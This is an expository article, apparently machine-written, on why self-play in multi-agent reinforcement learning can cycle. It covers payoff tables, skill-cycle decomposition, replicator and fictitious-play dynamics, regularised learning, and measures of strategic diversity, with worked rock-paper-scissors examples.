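# Strategic Diversity in Self-Play: Why Populations of Learning Agents Can Cycle Without Settling on One Best Policy

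## Self-play, best responses and what it means for strategies to cycle

Self-play trains a game-playing agent against copies of itself, saved versions from earlier in training, or other agents that are learning at the same time. The idea is more than half a century old. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï et al., 2020) traces it to a checkers program whose opponent used the same function for judging positions, so that both sides improved together. Self-play has since produced programs that play chess and Go better than any human. It can work without human games, and the opponents get stronger as the agent improves.

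Self-play also has a well-known failure. In some games, each new version of the agent beats the previous one, yet the hundredth version is no harder to beat than the first. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example, and it illustrates most of the ideas needed to understand the failure.

### Policies, payoffs and best responses

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

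For a single agent in a fixed environment, the best policy stays the same. When a second agent is also learning, the best policy changes, because each agent is part of the other's environment and changes with every update. A policy that won 90% of its games on Monday may face a quite different opponent on Tuesday.

In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. These are the scores of the player who chooses the row:

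| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This is a *payoff table*, which shows the average result of every policy against every other. The three policies are "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". For chess programs, each row would represent a trained network, and each entry would be an average over many games.

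A policy can also randomise. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. On average, rock then scores s − p, paper r − s and scissors p − r. The *best response* is the policy that scores highest against that opponent. Murphy uses the example of an opponent who has played rock 60% of the time. If the opponent splits the other rounds evenly between paper and scissors, rock scores 0, paper 0.4 and scissors −0.4, so the best response is to always play paper. That policy loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors.

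### Starting from rock

In the simplest scheme, which Hernandez and colleagues call naive self-play, the learner trains against opponents that all use its latest policy, replaces that policy with what it has learned, and repeats. Suppose training finds an exact best response each time and the first policy always plays rock.

If the first policy always plays rock, the second always plays paper, which is the best response to rock. The third plays scissors, the best response to paper, and the fourth plays rock, the best response to scissors. The fourth policy is therefore the same as the first, and the cycle repeats for as long as training continues. Someone who tracked only each new policy's win rate against its predecessor would see 100% at every step, which looks like excellent progress.

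Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that naive self-play produces overall progress only if beating the latest version of an agent means beating all the earlier ones too. This condition fails in rock-paper-scissors, where scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but scissors loses to rock.

A game is *transitive* if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Balduzzi and colleagues work with a stricter kind, in which every agent has a rating f and the result of agent v against agent w is f(v) − f(w). Naive self-play improves an agent in such a game. Agent v beats agent w only if f(v) is larger than f(w), so each version that beats its predecessor has a higher rating than all earlier versions and beats them too. Suppose each player names a whole number from 1 to 100 and the higher number wins. An agent that starts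 at 1 and makes small improvements goes to 2, then 3, and eventually to 100, where it stops because nothing beats it.

Self-play even has an advantage here over training against a fixed opponent. Under the Elo system, the usual rating scheme in chess, the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the rating gap, flat at both ends. An agent that trains against one weak opponent soon wins nearly every game. Further improvement then barely changes its score, so it has almost nothing to learn from. In self-play the opponent improves along with the agent, which keeps the gap small, where the curve is steep and improvement changes the score more.

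Self-play can stall even in a transitive game. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on self-play for continuous control tasks, notes that this can happen because training gets stuck at a local optimum or because the network cannot represent a better policy. An agent stuck at 60 in the number game has stalled for one of these reasons, not because it is cycling.

Rock-paper-scissors is the opposite extreme from the number game. Every row of its table sums to zero, so a policy that beats one opponent loses to another. Most games have elements of both.

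### Two things called a cycle

A *strategic cycle* is a property of a payoff table, so it exists whether or not any agent is trained. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) defines a cycle of length l as a list of l policies in which each policy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. For example, always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors form a cycle of length 3.

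In a *learning cycle*, the policy keeps returning during training to strategies it had left. The policy in the example above jumps from one pure move to the next, but the change can also be gradual. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a learner that shifts its probabilities gradually, and in rock-paper-scissors they circle around (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) without reaching it.

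To detect cycles in learning, Hernandez and colleagues save a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*, after every update and then play all the checkpoints against one another. If the policy improved steadily, each checkpoint would beat every earlier one and lose to every later one. If it cycles, a checkpoint beats its immediate predecessors, loses to some older ones, and may beat others that are older still.

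If each new policy beats the last and training returns to its starting point, the policies along the way form a strategic cycle by definition. A learning cycle of this sort therefore cannot occur in a transitive game. But training does not have to cycle just because the game contains a strategic cycle. Rock-paper-scissors contains one, and a suitable training method can still settle down, such as fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past play. Finding three trained agents that beat one another in a ring is therefore not, by itself, evidence that training cycled.

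*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes cyclic self-play as agents losing the ability to perform well against their own earlier versions. An agent that trains only against its latest version gets no reward for still being able to beat older ones, so it can forget how. If it loses to an old checkpoint, the new strategy may be inherently weak against the old one, or the network may have lost a skill it could have kept. The win rate alone is not enough to tell which happened.

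### An equilibrium that beats nobody

Rock-paper-scissors has a solution in the form of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. If both players choose each move a third of the time, then r, p and s are equal, the three differences given earlier are all zero, and neither player gains by switching. This is the game's only equilibrium. Murphy credits John von Neumann with proving in 1928 that an equilibrium exists in two-player zero-sum games, and John Nash with extending the result to general games in 1950. Both results depend on letting players randomise.

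*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of this kind of safety. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, take a pair of policies, pit a best-responding opponent against each of them, and average that opponent's two scores. If J(a, b) is player 1's average score when player 1 uses policy a and player 2 uses policy b, then

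exploitability = ½ × [ max over a′ of J(a′, b) − min over b′ of J(a, b′) ]

When both players always play rock, exploitability is ½ × [1 − (−1)] = 1, the worst possible value. It is 0.4 for the player who plays rock 60% of the time and 0 for the one-third mixture. Every policy in the series that started from rock has an exploitability of 1, from the first to the thousandth, so by this measure the run made no progress.

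"No single best policy" means that no policy beats all the others. The equilibrium mixture guarantees not losing on average, but it does not win on average either. Against an opponent that always plays rock, it draws on average, while always playing paper would win every round.

That guarantee is more useful in more complex games, where Rudolph and colleagues remark that even a strategy with low, non-zero exploitability tends to win reliably. This advantage doesn't appear in rock-paper-scissors, because every move scores 0 on average against the one-third mixture, so an opponent can't make a mistake. If we add a fourth move that loses to the other three, the same mixture wins whenever the opponent plays it.

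Self-play can cycle even when a game has an equilibrium that needs no randomness. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors-water, in which water draws with everything. Always playing water is a safe policy, and it scores the same against the other three moves as playing each of them a third of the time. Self-play that starts from rock can still cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever, because the best response to each is the move that beats it, which scores 1, while water scores only 0.

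The same work gives a reason to be wary of rock-paper-scissors as an example. Over a long run of the series, the moves average one third each, which matches the equilibrium only by a coincidence of the game's symmetry. The averages don't match in a two-move zero-sum game where the row player scores 1 if both players choose A, 4 if both choose B, and −2 if they differ. At equilibrium, each player chooses A two thirds of the time and the expected score is zero. Players who take turns best-responding alternate between A and B, so each chooses A half the time. A best-responding opponent would win an average of half a point a round against the averaged row player and a full point a round against the averaged column player.

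A single network can represent a mixed strategy by randomising its own moves, or a population of networks can do so if each plays one strategy and one network is drawn at random before every game. The two are indistinguishable in a single round of rock-paper-scissors. The choice matters in training because some learning algorithms can produce only deterministic policies, and any deterministic policy is maximally exploitable in rock-paper-scissors. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) spreads its mixture across a population of policies, which it grows by adding best responses to a chosen mixture of its members.

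### Playing without seeing everything

The cycle in rock-paper-scissors depends on neither player seeing the other's move before choosing. If the second player could see the first player's move, the policy "play whatever beats it" would win every round.

A game has *perfect information* when players move one at a time and know the full position and its history. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses Go as an example and contrasts it with Texas Hold'em poker, which has *imperfect information* because players hold private cards. Games with simultaneous moves also count as having imperfect information. According to Murphy, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, but can oscillate when information is imperfect. A game in which self-play converges can still have strategic cycles in its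 payoff table, and Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go has very long ones among its weaker strategies.

*Partial observability* is the same limitation in a world with space and time, where each agent receives an observation instead of the full state. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) uses four grid worlds in which each player sees only a window of the map around itself. Under partial observability, a good policy may have to draw on the history of what the agent has seen and done, and the agent can act to gain information. In a version of rock-paper-scissors played on a map, for example, an agent might scout its opponent before committing to a move. The game is then less like blind guessing and more like the case where the second player sees the first player's choice. The size of this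 change presumably depends on how much the players can see and how late they can change their minds.

### What "population size" counts

Many remedies for cycling involve more opponents of some kind, so papers on self-play often report a "population size", but the term doesn't refer to the same quantity in every paper.

McKee and colleagues define population size as the number of policies in training. They trained populations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 policies, and also 16 in a capture-the-flag game. The number of agents in one world was separate and ranged from two in a cooking game to eight in a traffic game. They drew the players for each episode from the population with replacement, so a traffic world with a population of 1 had eight agents, all controlled by the same policy. The two numbers are confused often enough that Zhang and colleagues specify that their "policy population size" is not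 the number of players.

Elsewhere the phrase refers to stored past opponents. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) and Czarnecki and colleagues both use it for the fixed number of strategies that a form of fictitious play keeps in memory. Only one new policy needs to be learning at any moment. The store can also grow without limit. In one scheme that Hernandez and colleagues compare, a copy of the learner joins the store after every episode, so an experiment that lengthens training also increases the number of past opponents to draw on.

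Rock-paper-scissors shows these differences. If a thousand agents all share one always-rock policy, a learner's best response is paper, just as it would be against a single agent. Three policies, one for each move, expose the learner to every move in the game. A store that holds rock, paper and scissors does the same, even if only one policy is learning. When the learner's opponents are drawn evenly from that store, every move scores 0 on average, so the learner gains nothing by favouring one.

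## Mathematical results on why learning circles instead of settling

Rock-paper-scissors is a pure cycle, in which no move is better overall than another. Trained agents usually differ in skill as well. The result of a match between two chess programs can reflect both their overall skill and how well one's style suits the other as an opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the payoffs always split into a part for skill and a part for cycles.

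### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

The theorem covers symmetric zero-sum games. Both players choose from the same set of agents, and φ(v, w), the result of v against w, is minus the result of w against v. Take a population of agents and let the rating f(v) be v's average result against all of them, itself included. Then

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

The bracket is a transitive game because it depends only on the difference in ratings. The remainder c is a *cyclic* game, meaning every agent's results in it average to zero.

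Suppose A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.2 and C beats A by 0.1:

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.167 |
| **B** | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.133 |
| **C** | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.033 |

On ratings alone, A should beat B by 0.3, A should beat C by 0.2, and C should beat B by 0.1. Subtracting these margins from the real results leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle with smaller payoffs, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.3. B beats C but has a lower rating because it loses so heavily to A.

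The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that their entry-by-entry products sum to zero. The table's sum of squares is therefore the sum of squares for skill plus that for the cycle. Over the three pairings, the squared results sum to 0.41. Skill accounts for 0.14 of this and the cycle for 0.27, so by this measure about two thirds of the table is cyclic.

A cyclic part is not the same thing as a strategic cycle. If A beat C by 0.1 instead of losing by 0.1, A would beat both of the others and there would be no strategic cycle, but a cyclic part of 0.23 would remain. The split also depends on who is in the population. Adding a second copy of B raises the rating gap between A and B from 0.3 to 0.375, although no result has changed. (Effective diversity, another measure from the same paper, weights agents by their share of a Nash equilibrium instead of equally.)

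### The disc game

The decomposition concerns payoffs, not training. To see what training does with a purely cyclic game, Balduzzi and colleagues use the *disc game*. An agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates v₁ and v₂, and its payoff against w is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This equals the length of v times the length of w times the sine of the angle from v anticlockwise to w. An agent therefore beats everyone in the half of the disc anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone in the other half. The agent at the centre draws with everyone, so it is the equilibrium.

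Three agents spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. At distance r from the centre, each beats the next by 0.866r², so the winning margin grows with r. The paper gives a radius of 0.866ε for payoffs of ε², but that radius gives payoffs of only about 0.65ε². The correct radius is about 1.075ε.

Now let an agent learn by gradient ascent against a copy of itself. The gradient of the payoff with respect to v is (w₂, −w₁), and the opponent w is currently equal to v. With a step size of 0.1, the new agent is

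(v₁ + 0.1v₂, v₂ − 0.1v₁)

If the first agent is (0.1, 0), the next two are (0.1, −0.01) and (0.099, −0.02). Each new agent beats the previous one by 0.1 times the square of that agent's length. Each step turns the agent clockwise by about 5.7 degrees and multiplies its length by √1.01, or about 1.005.

How the agent does against an earlier version of itself depends on how far it has turned since then. It beats the versions up to 31 steps back, which are less than half a turn behind it. It loses to the versions 32 to 63 steps back, but only narrowly to the last of these, because 63 steps make 359.8 degrees, almost a full turn. It wins again against the version 64 steps back.

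The agent also becomes more exploitable as its length grows. In a disc of radius 1, an agent of length 0.1 has an exploitability of 0.1, because the best response wins 0.1 against it. After 463 steps, or a little over seven laps, the agent reaches the rim and its exploitability is 1, even though it has beaten its predecessor at every step.

Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, show how to write symmetric zero-sum games as sums of disc games after a change of coordinates. The sum is exact when a finite number of disc games is enough, and is otherwise a best approximation. A transitive game can be written as a disc game by placing each agent at the point (f, 1), where f is its rating, so that the payoff is f(v) − f(w). Because agents must stay on that line, they can't circle, and the gradient only pushes them towards higher ratings. Whether self-play climbs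 or circles in this representation therefore depends on the directions in which the agents can move.

### Closed orbits, and why finite steps spiral outward

In rock-paper-scissors, learning changes the probability of each move, rather than moving a point in a plane as in the disc game. The standard model for this is the *replicator dynamic* from evolutionary biology, in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its score minus the population's average score. The same equations describe a single policy that gradually shifts probability towards moves that do well against a copy of itself.

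Let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. The population's average score is zero, so each move's growth rate, shown in brackets, is simply its score:

dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r)

The three growth rates sum to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. At the equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) the product is 1/27 (about 0.037), its largest possible value. A policy that starts anywhere else has a smaller product and keeps it, so it can never reach the equilibrium. A policy that starts at 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors has a product of 0.024 and follows a closed loop on which each move's share in turn rises to 60% and falls to about 13%.

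*From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) shows that if a larger symmetric zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. If the game has no such equilibrium, the strategies that appear in no equilibrium die out. For example, if rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move that loses to the other three, that move disappears, but the dynamic keeps cycling among the other three.

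A computer has to take finite steps, so the loop no longer closes. The usual discrete version of the replicator dynamic, *multiplicative weights*, multiplies each probability by e^(η × score), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. In rock-paper-scissors the three scores sum to zero, so the multiplication leaves the product r × p × s unchanged. The rescaling then divides this product by the cube of the new total. Except at the equilibrium, this total is greater than 1 because the exponential function curves upward, so the product falls at every step.

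With a step size of 1, for example, the shares (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) become (0.581, 0.289, 0.130), and the product drops from 0.0240 to 0.0218. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't stop it. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) gives a related result for two players who both use this rule in generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors. Every region around the equilibrium, however small, contains starting points from which play ends up far away.

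### Averages that settle while play keeps switching

The shares keep cycling, but their time averages match the equilibrium. On a closed loop, paper's share ends each lap where it began, so its growth rate, r − s, averages to zero over the lap. Rock and scissors therefore have the same average share. The same argument applied to scissors shows that paper's average equals rock's, so all three averages are one third. *Preference graphs* (2025) gives the general rule that, in a zero-sum game, the time average converges to equilibrium for any *no-regret* learner. A no-regret learner is one whose long-run average payoff is at least what the best fixed action would have earned.

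In fictitious play, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game, however the players break ties.

We can follow this by hand in rock-paper-scissors. Let both players start with rock and switch only when another move is strictly better against the past. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. Each run is three rounds longer than the one before:

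| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Latest run | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 rocks | 0.21 |
| 85 | 28 | 36 | 21 | 21 papers | 0.094 |
| 15,151 | 5,050 | 5,151 | 4,950 | 300 papers | 0.0067 |

The average policy becomes almost unexploitable, but the policy in use at any moment is still a single move, with an exploitability of 1. Longer training improves the average and makes switches between moves rarer. Someone who watched only rounds 14,900 to 15,100 would see paper in every round and might well conclude that learning had finished.

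For self-play, this means that the result of training is the whole history of policies rather than the last one. A program can store that history as checkpoints, but averaging them into one policy is harder. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) point out in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that neural networks are difficult to average over time. For example, averaging the weights of a network that plays rock and one that plays paper doesn't generally give a network that plays each half the time.

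### When the average fails too

Robinson's theorem applies only to zero-sum games. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) shows that this condition matters even in rock-paper-scissors, using a continuous-time relative of fictitious play. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, for instance when a win scores 1 and a loss −2, the average circles forever and approaches a triangle around the equilibrium. The triangle shrinks to the equilibrium point as the game becomes zero-sum, and the ordinary game is on the border between games where the average settles and games where it doesn't.

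Lloyd Shapley gave the classic counterexample in 1964. In a common version of his game, two players each pick a number from 1 to 3. The first player scores 1 if the numbers match. The second scores 1 if their number is one ahead of the first player's, with 1 counting as one ahead of 3. All other scores are 0, so the payoffs sometimes sum to 1 and sometimes to 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with equal probability.

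Under fictitious play, the players take turns switching. If both are playing 1, the second player eventually moves to 2 and the first follows. The second then moves to 3, and so on through six pairs of choices before the cycle repeats. Each run of rounds spent on one pair is longer than the last, and the lengths grow geometrically. In this version, each full cycle eventually takes about ten times as long as the one before. The latest few runs therefore always make up a large part of the history, and the average keeps swinging. In the zero-sum example, each run was only three rounds longer than the last, so the latest runs became a vanishing share of the total.

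In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) determine which cycles of this sort are stable. Their results cover games with any finite number of players and actions, under the replicator dynamic and continuous-time best-response dynamics. A cycle here is a repeating sequence in which each step specifies one pure choice per player, and only one player switches at a time. It is stable if play from a whole region of starting points follows it and approaches the same limit.

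They prove that a cycle is stable under one of the two dynamics exactly when it is stable under the other, and they give an efficient test for stability. Between switches, each action accumulates payoff at a constant rate, so one lap multiplies the list of accumulated payoffs by a fixed matrix. If the cycle is stable, the largest eigenvalue of that matrix is greater than 1 and the payoffs grow from lap to lap, as in Shapley's game. A cycle of more than four steps is stable if it meets a simpler condition, that at every point on it the next switch in the cycle is the only one that would leave the switching player at least as well off. Shapley's game meets this condition in its general form, which he defined by inequalities between the scores. So does a 1993 game by James Jordan with three players and two actions each. The version above has many scores of 0 and doesn't meet the condition, because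 when both players are playing 1, the second could move to 3 and still score 0, so one has to use the matrix test for it.

Rock-paper-scissors has no stable cycle in this sense. In a two-player game with a fully mixed equilibrium, a cycle of more than four steps keeps the averages away from equilibrium, and Robinson's theorem rules this out for zero-sum games. Four-step cycles are never stable because they lie side by side with other loops, and a small push moves play from one loop to another. Researchers looking for learning cycles that attract nearby play should therefore study games with more than two players or with payoffs that aren't zero-sum. Circling isn't always bad for the players in these games. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite earlier work showing that payoffs along the cycle in Jordan's game can be much better than at the equilibrium.

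Another 2026 result concerns zero-sum games and is narrower than its title suggests. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, looks at games where one player has many equilibrium strategies. Robinson's theorem guarantees that this player's average approaches the set of them, but not that it settles on one. An example, with payoffs to the row player:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
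|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

At equilibrium, the column player always chooses Right, and the row player may choose Top with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While the row player's average frequency of Top is inside that range, the column player chooses Right. Top and Bottom then have equal payoffs, so the row player has no reason to change and repeats the same action until the average leaves the range. The column player exploits this, and eventually the row player switches. In Moon's simulation of 10,000 rounds, the frequency of Top kept swinging between about 1/4 and 3/4.

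Moon proves that the average can't converge under any tie-breaking rule if four conditions hold:

- neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other action or mixture always beats;
- the row player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size among all mixtures;
- every one of them uses every action;
- the row player's average doesn't start inside that region.

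Under these conditions, the column player has only one equilibrium strategy, which is a pure action. In a symmetric game both players have the same equilibrium strategies, so the theorem doesn't apply to any symmetric game, including rock-paper-scissors. Although the average keeps drifting, it gets ever closer to the set of equilibrium strategies, so its exploitability still goes to zero.

### A pull that stops the circling

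Storing a growing history is awkward, so much recent work tries to make the current policy converge instead. The main method is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If the reference policy chooses all actions equally often, the penalty pushes the current policy towards random play.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*, study a version called *magnetic mirror descent*. At each step, the new policy π maximises

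(expected score of π) − α × KL(π, reference) − (1/η) × KL(π, current policy)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number α sets the strength of the pull, and η is again the step size. With α = 0, the update is multiplicative weights.

The pull works by making old results fade. Under multiplicative weights, a move that did well long ago keeps its whole advantage until bad results cancel it, and by then the policy has overshot. With a uniform reference, each step divides the logarithm of the ratio between any two moves' probabilities by 1 + αη. In rock-paper-scissors, one step from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), again with η = 1 but now with α = 1, leads to (0.459, 0.324, 0.217) and raises the product r × p × s from 0.024 to 0.032. The same step without the pull lowered it to 0.022.

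Sokota and colleagues prove that the current policies converge if

η ≤ α / L²

where L measures how strongly a change in the policies can change the scores. The distance to the resting point, which is KL for probabilities and half the squared length for plain coordinates, then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per step.

In the disc game, for example, L is 1, so with the reference at the centre, setting both η and α to 0.1 just meets the condition. Each update is the earlier gradient step followed by division by 1.01. The agent still turns by 5.7 degrees, but its length changes by a factor of √1.01 / 1.01, or about 0.995. It spirals inward at the same rate as it spiralled outward without the pull, and its length halves every 139 steps. With the same step size, it would still spiral outward if the pull were weaker than about 0.05, so the condition is about twice as strict as it needs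 to be in this game.

The drawback is that the resting point moves. With a uniform reference, the policies converge to a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player chooses actions with probability proportional to e^(score/α). Better actions are more likely, but no action has probability zero. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is still one third each, so testing the method on that game does not reveal the shift.

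In the two-move game from the previous section, the row player scores 1 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B and −2 otherwise. Here the pull shifts play away from the true equilibrium, in which both players choose A two thirds of the time. With α = 1, the row player ends up choosing A 57% of the time and the column player 70%, for an exploitability of 0.19. With α = 0.1, the figures are 66% and 67%, and the exploitability is 0.023. *The Harder Path* (2026) shows that, in general, the exploitability caused by the pull is at most proportional to the pull's strength.

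Convergence is slow when the pull is weak, however. If we lower both η and α to 0.01 in the disc game, halving the distance takes about 13,900 steps instead of 139.

One way to avoid this trade-off is to update the reference. Perolat and colleagues add the pull toward the reference to the rewards, solve the altered game, use its solution as the new reference, and repeat. They prove that these solutions converge to the equilibrium of the original game. DeepMind's Stratego program later used this approach. Another way is to keep the reference fixed and gradually weaken the pull.

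Recent papers differ on how much theory supports these two options. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes both as eventually reaching a Nash equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) distinguishes between the algorithms and reports no known convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent with a changing reference or a weakening pull. The support for that algorithm comes from experiments in small games. *EMAgnet* (2026) notes that Sokota and colleagues found a changing reference faster than a weakening pull, but only in *tabular* settings, where the program stores a separate set of probabilities for every situation.

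### What the theorems leave out

The main difference between these theorems and most self-play in practice is that the theorems assume policies stored in tables, while self-play usually trains neural networks. Changing what a table does in one situation doesn't affect the others. In a neural network, the same weights control many situations, so learning to beat today's opponent can change the response to an old one. Sokota and colleagues' theorem can also apply to updates of plain parameters, as in the disc game, but it requires the gradients to be *monotone*, a condition related to convexity that the payoffs of neural networks don't generally satisfy. Without it, an agent can cycle or get stuck for reasons unrelated to the game.

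Robinson's theorem also assumes exact best responses, whereas reinforcement learning finds approximate ones from a limited number of games. Errors matter most when two responses score nearly the same, which happens at every switch in rock-paper-scissors. *The Harder Path* partly addresses this problem by proving that the current policy converges under a regularised method when players see only noisy payoffs for the actions they took. But that result is for games given by a single payoff matrix, with no sequence of moves.

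These results partly extend to games with hidden information. Perolat and colleagues prove that unregularised learning can also return endlessly to its starting point in games played over many turns with private information, such as poker. For regularised learning in such games, Sokota and colleagues' guarantee applies to *sequence form*, which describes a policy by the probabilities of whole sequences of its own actions. Deep reinforcement learning instead chooses action probabilities separately in each situation. Sokota and colleagues tested regularised learning with this kind of policy on four small games, with between 54 and 9,300 non-terminal histories, and it converged. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* cites a more recent proof for policies of this kind.

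These results for games over many turns assume *perfect recall*, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done. An agent with a small memory may forget where it last saw its opponent while exploring a map, and the guarantees then no longer apply.

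## Payoff tables: measuring strategic variety and locating the cycles

A self-play run usually produces many checkpoints and a table of their results against one another. Nobody can tell by eye whether a table with three hundred rows contains a cycle, so researchers reduce it to a few numbers or a shape. These measures often disagree, and the reason is easiest to see in variants of rock-paper-scissors.

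### Counting cycles and independent rows

The most direct measure is the number of *three-cycles*, which are strategic cycles of length 3. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever the row agent beats the column agent and a 0 everywhere else. Then

three-cycles through agent i = i-th diagonal entry of A³

This entry counts the cycles in which i beats a second agent, the second beats a third, and the third beats i. Adding up the diagonal and dividing by 3 gives the total number of these cycles, which is 1 for rock-paper-scissors.

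Czarnecki and colleagues stop at length 3 because higher powers of A also count routes that pass through the same agent twice. But the fourth and fifth powers work too, because two agents can't both beat each other, so such a route needs at least six steps. The method doesn't work for longer cycles, and finding the longest cycle in a table is NP-hard.

The count of three-cycles doesn't depend on margins of victory, so three agents that each beat the next in a cycle 51% of the time count as much as rock, paper and scissors. Adding a second copy of scissors doubles the count from 1 to 2, although the population has learned nothing new. The count can also miss longer cycles. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while the other two pairs draw, the table has a cycle of length 4 but no three-cycles.

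Another measure is the *rank* of the payoff table, the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. Rock-paper-scissors has rank 2, because the scissors row is minus the sum of the other two. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves the rank at 2.

Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that the longest cycle gives a lower bound on this kind of complexity. Their example is a ring of n agents, whose table has rank n − 1 if n is odd and n − 2 if n is even. This holds if non-neighbouring agents always draw, but not in general. In the disc game, a hundred agents spaced evenly around the rim form a cycle of length 100, but their table has rank 2 because every payoff depends on two coordinates per agent. A purely transitive game with payoffs f(v) − f(w) also has rank 2, so rank can't distinguish transitive games from cyclic ones.

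Rank is also fragile. If the entries are estimates from a limited number of games, random errors make almost all the rows independent. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) uses a smoother relative called *expected cardinality*. If M is the payoff table and the λ's are the eigenvalues of M times its transpose, then

expected cardinality = Σ λ / (1 + λ)

Each independent direction adds between 0 and 1 to the total, and directions with small eigenvalues add almost nothing. For rock-paper-scissors, the eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0, so the total is 1.5.

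### Gamescapes and effective diversity

Balduzzi and colleagues prefer a geometric picture. Each row of the table is a list of results, so we can plot it as a point in a space with one dimension per opponent. The *gamescape* is the set of all mixtures of these points:

gamescape = { Σ αᵢ × (row i), where every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1 }

A point in the gamescape gives the average results, against each policy in the table, of a player who uses policy i with probability αᵢ. For rock-paper-scissors, the gamescape is a triangle with corners (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0). Its centre, (0, 0, 0), is the equilibrium. In general, the equilibria are the points with no negative coordinate, because those mixtures do not lose on average to any policy in the table.

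In a transitive game the gamescape is a line segment, since a higher rating improves the result against every opponent by the same amount. Its shape therefore distinguishes transitive games from cyclic ones, which the payoff table's rank does not. Adding a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors adds a fourth coordinate, but the shape is still a triangle. The triangle's area grows from 2.6 to 3.4 because results against scissors now count twice, so one should remove copies before comparing sizes.

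*Effective diversity* puts a number on how much the best agents in a population beat one another. Let p be a Nash equilibrium of the table and φᵢⱼ the result of agent i against agent j. Then

effective diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ max(φᵢⱼ, 0), summed over all i and j

Effective diversity is the average payoff to the first of two agents drawn independently from the equilibrium mixture, counting draws and losses as zero. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of ±1, the first agent wins three of the nine equally likely pairings, so effective diversity is 1/3. Adding a second scissors leaves it at 1/3, because the two copies share a probability of one third and together meet paper as often as before. If we add an agent that beats all three moves, the equilibrium consists of that agent alone. It only meets itself, so effective diversity falls to 0.

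Here are the measures side by side. Wins count 1 except in the last row, where the payoff is the difference in ratings:

| Population | Three-cycles | Rank | Gamescape | Expected cardinality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper | 0 | 2 | Segment | 1.0 | 0 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1 | 2 | Triangle | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| The same, plus a second scissors | 2 | 2 | Triangle | 1.67 | 1/3 |
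| Rock, paper, scissors, plus a dominant agent | 1 | 4 | Tetrahedron | 3.0 | 0 |
| Three agents rated 1, ½ and 0 | 0 | 2 | Segment | 1.2 | 0 |

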